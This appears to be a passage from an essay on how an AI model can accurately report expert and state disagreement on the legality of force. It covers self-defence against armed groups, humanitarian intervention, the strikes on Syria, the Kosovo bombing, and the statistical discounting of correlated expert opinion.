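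The International Court of Justice has touched three times on whether a state may use force in self-defence against an armed group when no other state is responsible for the group's attacks. In the Nicaragua case, it held that giving rebels weapons or logistical support is not itself an armed attack, although it may be illegal in other ways. A host state can therefore help a group considerably without becoming a lawful target. In a 2004 advisory opinion on Israel's barrier in occupied Palestinian territory, the Court seemed to assume that self-defence is a response to attacks by states. A year later, it rejected Uganda's claim that it had sent troops into the Democratic Republic of the Congo in self-defence. The Court found that the Congolese state was not responsible for the rebel attacks Uganda complained of, but it appeared to leave open whether a state may ever defend itself against a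 group acting alone. Lawyers still disagree about what the two later rulings mean, so an assistant would be overstating them if it said the Court had decided the question either way.

Counting states shows more clearly who has spoken, but the result depends heavily on what one counts. The committee cited letters to the Security Council from nine states that relied on self-defence to justify military action against the Islamic State group in Syria: Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, France, Norway, Turkey, the United Kingdom and the United States. It cited only four of them (Australia, Canada, Turkey and the United States) for the "unwilling or unable" test. The nine are about one in twenty of the UN's 193 members, and the four are about one in fifty. All of the nine except Australia belong to NATO.

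Both figures probably understate the support. Some senders said in their letters that they were helping Iraq defend itself, and the committee pointed out that this argument works only if Iraq had a right to strike the group across the border in Syria. Other states have acted similarly. Iran and Turkey have each attacked Kurdish groups in Iraq, Ethiopia has fought in Somalia, and Colombia bombed a guerrilla camp in Ecuador. However, most governments have said nothing in these letters, and their silence counts as acceptance only if the circumstances called for a reply. The committee saw "growing recognition" of a right to respond to armed groups, while Kress saw no consensus. Both can be correct, because support can grow for a long time before it becomes general agreement.

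### Humanitarian intervention and Koh's three camps

The Charter's text doesn't support using force to stop a massacre without the Security Council's approval, so the committee looked for a customary right in what states have done since the Cold War. When West African states intervened in Liberia's civil war in 1990, nobody condemned them for breaking the ban on force, and the Council's president praised their efforts. Britain justified protecting civilians in northern Iraq in 1991 on humanitarian grounds, but the United States relied on a Council resolution for the same operation. In 2005, after the Kosovo war, governments at a UN summit promised to act against genocide and similar crimes "through the Security Council". Few states have ever claimed a legal right to act without the Council, and only Britain has done so consistently, although Denmark published a broadly similar opinion in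 2013.

Most scholars therefore think there is too little state practice to establish a legal right of humanitarian intervention. But Christopher Greenwood and Fernando Tesón have argued that such interventions can be lawful, and others, including Adam Roberts and Thomas Franck, have placed the strongest cases in a grey area. The committee thought these minority views made it hard to call every humanitarian intervention "unquestionably unlawful". This matters because the International Criminal Court can convict a leader of the crime of aggression only for a "manifest" violation of the Charter, so an intervention could be illegal without amounting to that crime.

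Harold Koh, the State Department's chief lawyer from 2009 to 2013, divides international lawyers into three camps in his 2017 essay *Humanitarian Intervention*. The first holds that humanitarian interventions are always illegal and illegitimate. The second calls some of them "illegal but legitimate". The third, which includes Koh, Daniel Bethlehem, Steven Ratner, Jane Stromseth and Marc Weller, wants a better rule for deciding when they are legal. Koh wants to change the first two camps' shared view that these interventions are always illegal, but he concedes that a majority of scholars probably still hold it.

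The first two camps disagree about morality but agree about the law, so they belong on the same side of the legal question. An assistant could easily miss this and give each of the three camps a third of the answer. The third camp is harder to place. Koh calls for "better law", which suggests that the present law is not what he wants, but he also argues that the strict rule already fails to describe how states behave. His case is partly about what the law should be and partly about what it is.

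Koh argues against the first camp that the Charter's purposes include human rights as well as peace, and that a strict rule would leave other states with no real recourse if a permanent member of the Council killed its own citizens. He answers the second camp by pointing out that campaigners for interracial marriage changed the law rather than settling for calling such marriages illegal but legitimate. He also lists precedents, including India's intervention in what became Bangladesh, Vietnam's in Cambodia and Tanzania's in Uganda. The committee read all three differently, saying that the intervening governments mainly claimed self-defence and that other states condemned them. If the committee is right, the precedents show that states have used force to stop atrocities, but not that those states thought the law permitted force for that purpose.

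Koh's test has six parts. First, the crisis must disrupt international order, for example through large flows of refugees or the spread of chemical weapons, badly enough that it would probably soon create an imminent threat to the states that want to act. Second, a persistent veto must have blocked the Security Council, and those states must have tried everything else reasonably available. Third, they must use limited, necessary and proportionate force for genuinely humanitarian purposes, demonstrably improve the situation, and stop when the threat ends. Each of the other three parts strengthens their case: acting collectively, preventing the use of a banned means such as chemical weapons, and helping to prevent a crime such as genocide.

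A state that passed Koh's test would have an affirmative defence. It would still have done something that the Charter forbids on its face, but it would escape legal blame afterwards, as an ambulance driver might for running a red light. Because of the first condition, the test does not clearly permit intervention when a government slaughters people inside sealed borders without sending refugees abroad or threatening anyone else, which is the simple case people usually have in mind.

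Koh answers several objections. Critics worry that any president could invoke humanitarian motives, and he replies that good lawyers can apply a careful rule to "uncontested facts" and recognize a pretext. They also worry about a slippery slope, and he says that the present rule already leads towards doing nothing. He admits that he shares his critics' distrust of Donald Trump, then in his first year as president, but argues that American institutions and public pressure can restrain a president. His answer about pretexts is the weakest, because the facts of an atrocity are often contested when a government wants to bomb, and usually no court rules on them later.

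Other lawyers object to the method. The committee warned that building a moral case into legal analysis confuses what the law should be with what it is.

In *Is Humanitarian Intervention Legal?* (2011), Ian Hurd rejects the assumption that the law must contain one answer. Hurd argues that conventional accounts of the sources of international law can support both positions, so that humanitarian intervention is "at once legal and illegal". On this view, the law matters because governments can use it to justify their policies. Hurd's claim is about which arguments a lawyer can construct by accepted methods, not how many lawyers and states find each argument convincing, so it would be a mistake for an assistant to present the question as evenly balanced on that basis. An assistant can accept the claim and still report that most lawyers and states consider humanitarian intervention illegal.

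### Reading the strikes on Syria

The strongest recent test of these arguments came in Syria. On 6 April 2017, the United States fired missiles at a Syrian air base after a chemical attack that it blamed on the Syrian government. On 13 April 2018, after another alleged chemical attack, the United States, Britain and France bombed three sites in Syria. The Security Council had authorized neither operation, and Syria had not attacked any of the three countries.

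In 2017, Koh tentatively thought the first strikes were "not illegal". He considered it too early to say whether they met his own test, particularly the parts about limited force and collective action. Their legality, he wrote, could depend on what happened next, especially on whether the Council condoned them. He put more weight on how other governments reacted, saying that "law-abiding states" were treating such strikes as lawful even though a majority of academics might think them illegal. If that continued, he warned, scholars' views and state practice would diverge further.

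De Beer and Tladi (2019), two South African scholars, read the reactions to the second strikes in nearly the opposite way. Tladi was then a member of the UN International Law Commission, whose conclusions on customary law appeared earlier. In *The Use of Force against Syria*, they reviewed what governments said in public and in the Security Council. Many supported the strikes, and Spain and Estonia called them proportionate. Others, such as Ireland and Norway, expressed only "understanding". But of the three governments that carried out the strikes, only Britain told the Council that humanitarian intervention was its legal basis. The United States called the operation "justified, legitimate and proportionate", and France said that it fitted the UN's values. Belgium had defended the Kosovo bombing with a legal argument in 1999, but in 2018 it too expressed only understanding.

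Russia asked the Council to condemn the strikes and lost, with three votes in favour, eight against and four abstentions. According to de Beer and Tladi, the legal scholar Monica Hakimi argued that states' overall reaction treated the operation as if it were lawful, and so deprived the ban on force of its effect in this instance. They reply that the Council often fails to condemn illegal force for political reasons, that its votes do not by themselves change customary law, and that what matters is what each state said about the law. Ivory Coast, for example, voted against Russia's text but told the same meeting that the Council must authorize any use of force to keep the peace.

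The vote is weak support for legality, even if such votes count as evidence of it. Three of the eight states that opposed the resolution had carried out the strikes. Among the other twelve members, five voted against it, three voted for it and four abstained. Hakimi thought that states had condoned one operation without setting a standard for others, so an assistant that listed her beside Koh as a supporter of a general right of humanitarian intervention would misreport her view.

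De Beer and Tladi give considerable weight to governments that a reader of Koh's phrase about law-abiding states might overlook. Bolivia and Equatorial Guinea told the Council that the strikes violated the Charter. Outside the Council, Namibia called unilateral action incompatible with the Charter, and South Africa said that even the use of chemical weapons could not justify air strikes without the Council's authorization. Two scholars cannot speak for the whole global South, and its governments were divided, with Saudi Arabia, Qatar, Oman and the United Arab Emirates backing the strikes. All four belong to the Group of 77, which had rejected any right of humanitarian intervention, so their support is poor evidence that they had accepted such a right.

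Parts of de Beer and Tladi's reading are less convincing. They treat Sweden's call to respect the Charter as a veiled suggestion that the strikes were illegal, although a government that thought them legal could have said the same thing. They explain the failed resolution by politics, but treat statements that favour their own view as matters of legal principle. They also object that when states intervene, it is not because a rule obliges them to, but nobody claims that it is, and the question is whether states believe they are *permitted* to intervene. Their main conclusion still holds, because a new exception to such a basic rule would need many states to claim it, and in April 2018 only one of the three states that carried out the strikes did so.

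Governments also disputed the facts. Russia and Syria said international inspectors had already found no chemical weapons at one of the targets, a research centre, and workers there said it developed medicines. Algeria thought the states should have waited for the results of an investigation into the alleged chemical attack. Koh's test depends on lawyers being able to tell a real emergency from a pretext, but governments could not agree on what had happened before the missiles were launched.

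### Why the camps persist

Better evidence would settle some of these disagreements but not all. Selvadurai, an official in Britain's foreign ministry, used to assume that even a difficult legal question has one right answer that a good lawyer will eventually find, but stopped after seeing respected lawyers disagree fundamentally over Kosovo, Afghanistan and Iraq. In *Investigating Law, War and the Penumbra of Uncertainty*, the opening chapter of a book on the subject, Selvadurai attributes such disputes partly to vague rules. The Charter most clearly forbids what its drafters had just lived through, the open invasion of one state by another to take its land. Most modern wars differ from that in several ways at once. The plainly lawful shades into the plainly unlawful through what the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart called a "penumbra of uncertainty".

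Lawyers also have to make predictions when they apply the law on the use of force. To decide whether an attack is imminent, they estimate what an enemy is about to do. To decide whether force is necessary, they judge whether diplomacy or sanctions would have worked. To decide whether force is proportionate, they compare the harm it will cause with the harm it will prevent. Each judgment depends partly on what would have happened under a different choice, which nobody can check afterwards. When Selvadurai gave lawyers four fictional scenarios, their opinions varied even though they all had the same facts.

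Lawyers fill these gaps with their general beliefs about politics and war. At one end of Selvadurai's range, *restrictivists* read the exceptions to the ban on force narrowly. They keep close to the Charter's words and want overwhelming state practice before they accept a new rule. They also tend to think that force without the Council's approval does more harm than good, and they distrust the powerful states most likely to use it. *Expansionists*, at the other end, read the exceptions broadly. They look to the Charter's wider purposes, accept less practice as proof of change, and more often expect force to prevent greater harm. Each side's beliefs about law and war support each other, so a new case is unlikely to change anyone's mind. In the Syrian reactions, for example, restrictivists will look for states that made an explicitly legal claim, while expansionists will look for states that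 objected.

To test this account, Selvadurai approached 79 international lawyers based in Britain. Thirty-one took part: 30 gave interviews and 23 completed at least part of a questionnaire. Sixteen were scholars, eight were practising lawyers and seven had worked as government lawyers. They came from ten countries. Selvadurai also analysed fifteen scholarly writings on Kosovo, Afghanistan and Iraq, the International Court's three judgments on self-defence, and the separate opinions that 22 judges wrote in those cases.

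*Law, War and the Penumbra of Uncertainty*, the book that grew out of this research, reports that the lawyers' views on legality broadly matched their views on politics, strategy and ethics. However, most expansionists, who were readier to use force, still accepted some legal prohibitions they believed were politically or morally wrong. Most restrictivists, who were warier of force, accepted some legal justifications they disliked. The two groups' methods of argument also overlapped. Expansionists sometimes argued from the strict text when it helped their case for force, and restrictivists sometimes argued from broader principles against it.

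The survey is evidence about how lawyers reason. Selvadurai chose participants for their influence and range of opinion, and does not claim to measure the views of British lawyers as a whole. Fewer than half of the people approached agreed to take part. At least three participants, Noam Lubell, Christian Henderson and Christian Tams, also sat on the International Law Association's committee, so adding the two groups together would count some people twice. The study found a correlation, which does not show how much lawyers' politics shape their legal views or how much their legal training shapes their politics.

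Selvadurai also warns against concluding that the whole field is uncertain. In most cases the rules on force are clear and nobody seriously contests them. Disputes like these arise in marginal cases, but lawyers write most about the cases that divide them. A language model that learned the subject from their writing could easily treat disputed cases as typical and describe an ordinary illegal invasion as a question on which experts disagree.

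## How far the findings about science apply to law

Most experiments on false balance used scientific topics, so some of their lessons may not hold when the experts are lawyers and the question is whether a war is legal. Climate scientists' agreement that the planet is warming is evidence about a fact that does not depend on it. But customary law would change if governments generally came to accept humanitarian intervention as lawful and acted accordingly.

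### What a split means in each field

When scientists are evenly split about a fact, nobody knows the answer yet, but an even split among governments over whether custom permits something can show that it does not. The International Law Commission (2018), drawing on the International Court of Justice's opinion on nuclear weapons, says that states have not accepted a practice as law if they are "profoundly divided" over whether it is law. The UN Charter already bans force, so a proposed customary exception for humanitarian intervention fails while states remain deeply divided about it. Their disagreement is therefore a reason to think humanitarian intervention illegal, and an assistant would be wrong to present it as a sign that the legal question is evenly balanced.

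This reasoning applies to claims that a new customary rule exists, but it does not settle what the Charter's words mean. States also disagree about whether "if an armed attack occurs" covers an attack that is about to begin, and that disagreement leaves the meaning in dispute. A restrictivist would say that the literal reading applies by default, but the two sides disagree about that too.

Like a scientific consensus, a customary rule does not need unanimity. The Commission asks for broad and representative acceptance with little or no objection.

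The law can also change while experts are studying it. According to *Striking Grotian Moment*, a law journal article, most countries and experts denied before April 2018 that custom allowed humanitarian intervention without the Security Council. The article considers whether that month's strikes on Syria may have turned an emerging right into law. De Beer and Tladi's review of what governments said suggests that they did not, and the Commission insists that a custom always takes some time to form. Still, the question is a reasonable one, whereas it would make no sense to ask whether a conference had changed the climate's sensitivity to carbon dioxide. A survey of lawyers can be accurate when conducted and wrong ten years later, even if none of the lawyers made a mistake. A language model that learned the law mainly from older writing can be wrong for the same reason.

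New measurements test climate scientists' predictions every year. The nearest legal equivalent is a court's judgment, but Selvadurai notes in *Investigating Law, War and the Penumbra of Uncertainty* that the International Court of Justice rarely considers disputes about the use of force. The Court can decide a case between two states only if both have accepted its authority, and its judgment binds only them. Selvadurai cites the legal scholar Anthony D'Amato's view that eminent lawyers can claim some ability to predict what a judge would decide. If no judge decides the question, nobody learns which lawyers predicted well, and a mistaken opinion can go uncorrected for decades.

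### What scholars' writings are for

Under Article 38 of the Statute of the International Court of Justice, the main sources the Court applies are treaties, custom and general principles of law. Article 38(1)(d) adds court decisions and the teachings of "the most highly qualified publicists of the various nations", meaning writers on international law, as a "subsidiary means" of finding the rules. A scholar's article about humanitarian intervention is a report on the evidence, which is mainly the conduct and statements of governments.

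Such reports are useful because few people have time to read seventy years of diplomatic records. But the Commission gives three reasons for caution in its United Nations commentary. Writers sometimes argue for the law they want without saying so, they may reflect a national viewpoint, and their work varies greatly in quality. The Commission adds that the quality of a particular work matters more than its author's reputation.

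The International Law Commission is preparing more detailed guidance. Its *Subsidiary means for the determination of rules of international law* (2025) lists six things to consider when weighing such material: how representative it is, how good the reasoning is, how expert the people are, how far they agree, how states and others have received it and, where relevant, what mandate the body had. A head count measures only one of these, the level of agreement. The Commission adopted this text on first reading on 27 April 2026 and worked through the explanatory commentaries in July, according to its *Daily Bulletin* (2026).

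Lawyers still disagree about how much scholars' writings should count. *From Teachings as Repositories to Teachings as Gateways* (2026), a post on the international law blog Opinio Juris, discusses a case between Germany and Italy in which the majority and two dissenting judges treated such writings differently, and suggests that this may have contributed to their different conclusions.

### When experts and governments diverge

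The same blog published the best-known example of a gap between the two groups. On 7 April 2017, within a day of the American missile strike on Syria, the law professor Julian Ku compared the reactions of experts and governments in Opinio Juris' *Almost Everyone Agrees that the U.S. Strikes Against Syria are Illegal* (2017). He found that nearly every expert except Harold Koh thought the strikes violated the UN Charter. Letters Blogatory's *Non-expert Thoughts On The Syria Attack* (2017) quotes one of those experts, Marko Milanovic, who wrote that he could not imagine "even a remotely plausible argument" that the strikes were lawful.

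Few governments said anything similar. Ku found that only Russia and Iran had condemned the strikes vigorously. Britain "fully" supported them, Turkey called them "positive", and Japan backed America's resolve against chemical weapons. France and Germany said Syria's president alone was responsible for what had happened. When a reporter asked China's foreign ministry whether the strikes were within international law, it called for calm and a political settlement.

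Ku asked whether governments were treating the strikes as a one-off or whether the ban on force had lost much of its influence on them. He did not conclude that the experts were wrong about the law. His samples were also rough. The expert opinion came from people who published within 24 hours, and all seven lawyers he named had worked for the American government or taught at American law schools. He said his survey of governments was incomplete.

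Koh drew a stronger conclusion from the same material. He claimed that "law-abiding states" were treating the strikes as "not illegal", citing only Ku's post, but none of the governments quoted there called the strikes legal. Another law professor, Adil Haque, asked in a comment under the post whether any state had actually said that the strikes were lawful. The closest he had seen was "proportionate", and he could not tell whether that was meant as a legal claim.

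If many governments had said that the strikes were lawful and kept acting on that view, the rule the scholars were describing would eventually have ceased to exist. In climate science, even a hundred governments that rejected the scientists' findings would be mistaken. But in April 2017 most governments did not address the legal question that the experts were answering. An assistant can accurately say that most of the lawyers who commented thought the strikes illegal and that few governments criticized them on legal grounds, but it would be wrong to present these as two sides of one debate.

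### What silence proves

Koh's argument works only if the governments' failure to object counts as acceptance. The International Law Commission allows for this in conclusion 10, but only if states fail to react "over time" and two conditions hold. First, the circumstances must have called for a reaction, for example because the conduct harmed the silent state's own rights or interests. Second, the state must have been in a position to react, meaning it knew about the conduct and had enough time and ability to respond. These conditions are meant to rule out silence that has nothing to do with the law. A government may say nothing because it depends on American aid, has no lawyer free to study the question, or is glad to see Syria's president punished.

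One day of silence after the 2017 strikes therefore proves almost nothing. Every government knew about them, but few had had time to form a legal view. The Commission also gives less weight to statements that officials make in the heat of the moment, and most of the statements Ku collected were of this kind.

Over a longer period the answer is less clear. A defender of Koh could point out that some conduct affects nearly every state, as the Commission accepts, and that weak states depend most on the ban on force. If they repeatedly said nothing while stronger states bombed without authorization, their silence would start to look like acceptance. But many of them had already objected through the Group of 77. The Commission says nobody can expect states that object to an emerging rule to repeat themselves on every occasion, especially when others already know their position, and the same reasoning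 applies here.

Even when governments do speak, someone has to interpret their statements. Just Security's *Mapping States’ Reactions to the U.S. Strikes Against Syria of April 2018* sorts reactions by political support and by what each government said about legality. For example, it separates states that condemned the strikes and called them illegal from those that condemned them while referring to the Charter. It generally treats an expression of "understanding" as a form of support, whereas de Beer and Tladi classify it separately. Both choices are defensible, but they produce different totals from the same statements. Before an assistant says that "most governments supported the strikes", it should check which method produced the total.

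### Two uses for a count of lawyers

Suppose 80 of 100 specialists surveyed consider a war illegal. An assistant might use that figure to tell a user what the profession thinks, or to infer that the war is probably illegal. The survey must meet different requirements for each use.

To report what the profession thinks, the assistant needs the hundred lawyers to be representative of it, but it doesn't matter why they hold their views. Even if all those who think the war illegal copied that view from the same textbook, 80% of the lawyers still hold it.

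To infer what the law is, the assistant also needs to know how independently the lawyers reached their views. If the textbook was wrong, everyone who relied on it is wrong in the same way, and asking more of them will not reveal the mistake. Statisticians describe this with a correlation, *r*, which here measures how far any two lawyers' errors tend to go in the same direction. It is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they always make the same error. Averaging *n* independent judgements divides the random error (strictly, its variance) by *n*. When the judgements are correlated, the averaging removes less of it, and the group is worth only

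n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent judges. With 100 lawyers and a correlation of 0.3, the bottom of the fraction is 1 + 99 × 0.3, or 30.7, so the hundred carry about as much information as three independent lawyers. With a correlation of 0.05 they are worth about 17.

| Lawyers asked | Worth in independent lawyers if *r* = 0.05 | Worth in independent lawyers if *r* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.9 | 2.7 |
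| 100 | 16.8 | 3.3 |
| 1,000 | 19.6 | 3.3 |

However many lawyers the survey includes, they can never be worth more than 1/*r* independent lawyers, which is 20 in the middle column and about 3.3 in the last. These correlations are illustrative, since nobody seems to have measured the real one. The formula also assumes that all the lawyers are equally reliable and every pair is equally correlated. The correlation is between the lawyers' errors, so it doesn't include agreement that comes from reading the record correctly.

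There is reason to think the real figure is well above zero. Selvadurai suggests that restrictivists and expansionists often absorb their shared assumptions partly from the people around them, without realizing it. *The ILC Study on Teachings as Subsidiary Means*, by Zammit Borda, Mandelbaum and Pelliconi, discusses a finding by the International Law Commission's special rapporteur that international courts have relied on a remarkably narrow and mostly Western group of writers. Law students everywhere then read the judgments that rely on those writers.

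Asking different kinds of lawyers helps more than asking more lawyers of the same kind. If the hundred came equally from two legal traditions whose errors were uncorrelated with each other, and the correlation within each tradition stayed at 0.3, they would be worth about 6.4 independent lawyers, nearly twice as many as before. This is a statistical reason for the Commission's emphasis on the "coinciding views" of experts from various legal systems and regions in its text on subsidiary means.

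Climate scientists share teachers and assumptions too, but they can check their conclusions against thermometers, satellites and ice cores, which are unlikely to all be wrong in the same way. Lawyers mostly reread the same Charter, the same few judgments and the same records of what governments said.

The discount for correlated views does not apply to states in the same way. If 134 governments endorse a statement that one of them drafted, their views are highly correlated, but their acceptance still helps to make the rule in question. The Commission warns that governments often support resolutions for political reasons. This is a reason to check whether each government meant the statement as a legal claim, but not to count the 134 as a handful of independent witnesses.

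### Open letters

An open letter, such as the one that international lawyers signed about the 2026 strikes on Iran, shows how many people signed it but not how many specialists saw it. A hundred signatures could be 83% of 120 specialists or 5% of 2,000. Specialists who didn't sign don't necessarily disagree. They may work for a government, object to one paragraph or never have heard of the letter.

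The 31,000 supposed signatories of the petition against the climate consensus are a small fraction of the millions of people with science degrees, so the number is misleading on its own. Selvadurai's study was much smaller, but it reported how many lawyers it approached, so readers can see how many views are missing. Signatories also endorse a single text, often after seeing who else has signed, so their number is even weaker evidence of what the law is than the same number of separately written opinions would be.

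If a hundred qualified lawyers sign a letter saying that a war is illegal, an assistant cannot claim that only a fringe thinks so. It also cannot say that "most" international lawyers think so, unless it has other evidence about those who did not sign.

### Whether the law is too indeterminate for consensus to matter

Some theorists would say that counting lawyers is pointless because international law gives them nothing definite to agree about. Selvadurai quotes Martti Koskenniemi's claim in *From Apology to Utopia* that indeterminacy is a "structural property" of international law. Koskenniemi argues that a legal argument has to stay close to what states actually do, or it becomes wishful thinking, but it also has to provide grounds for condemning what they do, or it becomes an excuse for the powerful. These requirements conflict, so an opponent can always attack an argument for failing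 one of them. For example, an expansionist can say that the strict ban on force ignores how states behave, and a restrictivist can reply that a rule that follows states' behaviour will never stop anyone. If Koskenniemi is right, a consensus among lawyers might show only which arguments are in fashion.

The usual reply is that some cases are clear, such as an open invasion to annex a neighbour's territory. Hart called these "plain cases". A clever lawyer could write a defence of the invasion but would convince very few other lawyers. Koskenniemi also accepts that legal institutions lean in predictable directions, so he does not think lawyers' conclusions are random.

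The reply works for the plain cases but doesn't settle the disputed ones. In disputed cases, as with Hurd's argument, an assistant can still report what most lawyers think. But the objection weakens the inference from their opinion to what the law is, because even a hundred fully independent lawyers could not discover an answer that does not exist.

Legal philosophers distinguish questions whose right answer is hard to find from questions that have no single right answer. Selvadurai points out that the two usually look identical to an outsider, and an assistant usually cannot tell which kind it is facing. Persistent disagreement among lawyers does not settle whether a question has a single right answer.

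### Which experimental findings carry over

Koehler's finding is the most likely to apply to law. He found that a pair of opposing comments makes readers less able to judge how far experts agree, even when the readers also have a full count of the experts' views. His experts were film critics and economists rather than natural scientists. A film's overall score only summarizes what critics think of it, so the effect does not depend on there being an independent fact behind the experts' opinions. Koehler expected the effect partly because earlier research had found that vivid individual cases influence people more than statistical summaries do, and there is no obvious reason why law would be an exception.

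An answer about the Syria strikes that set Milanovic's vivid remark beside Koh's "not illegal" would give equal space to the view of nearly all the experts in Ku's sample and a view that Ku could attribute only to Koh. Readers would probably think the experts were more divided than they were, even if the answer also said that most of them thought the strikes illegal. The effect might be small, as it was for Koehler's films. It might also be larger than in his experiments, because his participants saw exact numbers, while a user asking about a war will usually get only a word like "most".

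A weight-of-evidence statement should also help users estimate what lawyers think, because it tells them directly. In climate science, such a statement describes only one group of experts, but on a legal question it has to specify whether the weight of opinion is among governments, scholars or both. No experiment described here tested whether readers notice this difference, or whether they take "most experts say it is illegal" as a claim about governments too.

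The findings on persuasion are harder to apply to law. Even if the gateway model is right about science, someone who learns that most lawyers consider a war illegal can fully believe it and still support the war because they think saving lives matters more than the Charter. Loyalty may also interfere, since people judging their own country's war have more at stake than Koehler's participants had in judging a film. Koehler mentions in his introduction that the public has to rely on experts for questions such as whether Western military intervention would benefit Syrians, but he didn't ask participants a question like that in any of his experiments.

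No one in this research has measured how readers respond when an answer overstates agreement among lawyers. The disputes about the use of force would be good for testing this. For example, researchers could tell readers that "international law permits" strikes on an armed group in a state unable to stop it, then ask them how many governments and how many scholars accept that claim.

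## Splitting a question into its legal, factual and moral parts

"Was NATO justified in bombing Yugoslavia in 1999?" can be a question about the law, about what was happening in Kosovo, or about whether the bombing was morally right. Experts who seem to disagree are often answering different questions. An assistant has to work out which question each expert is answering before it can report how far they disagree. It can start by splitting the user's question into six smaller ones.

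| Question | What kind of evidence answers it | Who is qualified to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Which rule applies? | Treaties and Security Council resolutions | International lawyers |
| Is the rule settled? | What governments do and say about the law, court rulings, reviews of scholarly opinion | Lawyers who have studied that record, and the states whose acceptance makes custom |
| What happened? | Monitors' reports, refugee counts, forensic evidence | Investigators and specialists on the country |
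| How does the rule apply to these facts? | Legal reasoning and comparison with earlier cases | Judges, or international lawyers if no court has ruled |
| What forecast does the judgement rest on? | Results of similar operations, the forces available, the leaders' past conduct | Military and regional analysts, none of whom can be certain |
| Was it morally right, and was it wise? | Moral argument and, for wisdom, the results | Nobody has final authority, though historians and people who lived through it may know more |

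An expert may be qualified to answer one of these questions but not another. A law professor who says that Kosovo's refugees were fleeing NATO's bombs rather than Serbian police is making a factual claim, and expertise in the UN Charter does not make that claim more reliable.

The assistant does not have to show the user all six. Someone who asks only whether the bombing was legal may not want a moral assessment. But if the user asks whether it was "justified", that could mean legally or morally, so the assistant should cover both or ask which the user means.

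### Which rule applied to Kosovo

Kosovo was a province of Serbia, which together with Montenegro made up Yugoslavia. Most people in Kosovo were ethnic Albanians. By 1998 an Albanian guerrilla force was attacking the police, and Yugoslav forces were responding with violence against civilians. The Security Council passed three binding resolutions that year, one of which demanded that Yugoslavia withdraw the units it was using against civilians. In January 1999 Yugoslav forces killed 45 people in the village of Račak. Peace talks failed in March, and NATO bombed Yugoslavia from 24 March to 10 June, by which time Yugoslavia had agreed to withdraw from Kosovo.

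Part of the legal question is easy to answer. Franchini and Tzanakopoulos, in *The Kosovo Crisis*, point out that none of the three resolutions authorized force and that no NATO state claimed self-defence. Belgium and France argued that the resolutions gave NATO a legal basis, but even Christopher Greenwood, who defends the campaign's legality in *Humanitarian intervention: the case of Kosovo* (2002), accepts that they did not authorize it. The campaign was therefore legal only if customary law contained a right of humanitarian intervention.

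In October 1998 the British government sent its NATO allies a note saying that international law allowed the use of force without the UN Security Council's authorization if three conditions were met. There had to be convincing and generally accepted evidence of extreme humanitarian distress on a large scale. It had to be objectively clear that only force would save lives. And the force had to be necessary, proportionate and limited to relieving the distress.

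Greenwood defends a similar right, relying mainly on the interventions in Liberia in 1990 and Iraq in 1991 and 1992, to which few governments objected. Greenwood admits that many governments reject the principle of humanitarian intervention, but argues that their reactions to actual cases count for more than their abstract statements.

Ian Brownlie gave the opposing view in *Kosovo Crisis Inquiry* (2000), a memorandum to a British parliamentary committee. According to Franchini and Tzanakopoulos, he reviewed what lawyers had written before Kosovo and found that only a minority supported a right of humanitarian intervention. They add that in 1999 only Belgium and Britain clearly relied on such a right, while the Netherlands came close. Germany's foreign minister had said in advance that NATO's decision must not become a precedent. Michael Matheson, a former State Department lawyer, later explained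 that many NATO members, including the United States, did not accept humanitarian intervention as a separate legal ground.

Outside NATO, Russia, China, India and a group of Latin American states called the bombing a breach of the Charter or an act of aggression. Franchini and Tzanakopoulos also count the Non-Aligned Movement, which then had 114 members, among those that considered the bombing unlawful. Its position is less certain, because the passages they quote from its declaration call for an end to the fighting but do not say that NATO had broken the law.

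The case against legality is stronger, partly because Greenwood's own point about actual cases applies to Kosovo. Most of the states that took part chose not to claim the right that would have made their action legal. Franchini and Tzanakopoulos report that most commentators consider the campaign unlawful.

Greenwood and Brownlie had also acted for opposite sides when Yugoslavia sued ten NATO members at the International Court of Justice, Greenwood for Britain and Brownlie for Yugoslavia. Both disclosed this in their writing. Their arguments can still be good, but each side in a lawsuit has a lawyer however weak its case, so an assistant that presented the two as a sample of expert opinion would make a lopsided question look evenly split. The Court never decided who was right, because it found that it had no jurisdiction.

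British ministers sounded more certain of the law at some times than at others. In November 1998 a Foreign Office minister, Baroness Symons, told Parliament that there was "no general doctrine of humanitarian necessity", although exceptional cases had arisen. Littman records in *Kosovo* that four months later the defence secretary said the government was "in no doubt" that NATO was acting within the law. The two statements are compatible, but someone who heard only the second would not have known how narrow and disputed the legal basis was.

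### What the verdict assumed about Kosovo

Even someone who accepts the British conditions has to decide whether Kosovo met them. Some of the facts were well established. The UN Secretary-General estimated that the fighting had driven more than 230,000 people from their homes by September 1998. By then the Security Council had also warned of an "impending humanitarian catastrophe".

Other facts remained in dispute, especially whether Yugoslav forces began systematically expelling Albanians before the bombing or only after it began. The Independent International Commission on Kosovo, which reported in 2000, could not tell whether the bombing had provoked the expulsions, but it concluded that the bombing had created conditions that made them feasible. To settle the dispute, an assistant would need refugee records and witness accounts, not lawyers' opinions about customary law.

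The British case also rested on forecasts that Yugoslav forces would cause a catastrophe if NATO did nothing and that bombing would prevent it. Several NATO members expected the campaign to last only a few days, but it lasted eleven weeks. Greenwood accepts that air power could do very little to stop the expulsions directly, and that the only hope was to make the Yugoslav government give in. It eventually did, but nobody can check what would have happened without the bombing.

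Jonathan Charney objected to this reliance on forecasts. In *Anticipatory Humanitarian Intervention in Kosovo* (1999), he argued that NATO had acted on the government's past conduct and on future risks, without proof that widespread grave abuses were under way. He feared that powerful states would use the precedent in weaker cases. A reader who doubts one of the forecasts can accept Greenwood's view of the law but reject his verdict on Kosovo. An assistant that reports the verdict should therefore also report the forecasts.

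Another problem is who decides whether the conditions have been met. Franchini and Tzanakopoulos argue that the ban on force loses its effect if each state decides for itself. If the Security Council decides, a permanent member can veto the finding just as it could have vetoed the operation.

### "Illegal but legitimate"

The Commission on Kosovo concluded that NATO's campaign was "illegal but legitimate". According to Rogers, in *Humanitarian Intervention and International Law*, it also wanted the law to permit intervention when a state commits severe and sustained abuses or when its collapse exposes people to great suffering. The Commission therefore gave separate answers about what the law was, whether NATO's action was defensible anyway, and what the law should become. An assistant that reported only "legitimate" would wrongly suggest that the Commission agreed with Greenwood about the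 law.

Other writers also separated the legal question from the moral one. Cassese, in *Ex iniuria ius oritur*, thought that NATO's use of force was ethically justified but contrary to international law. Guicherd, in *International Law and the War in Kosovo*, thought that it was morally and politically necessary, but that the question of its legality still mattered because the international order established in 1945 depends on the answer.

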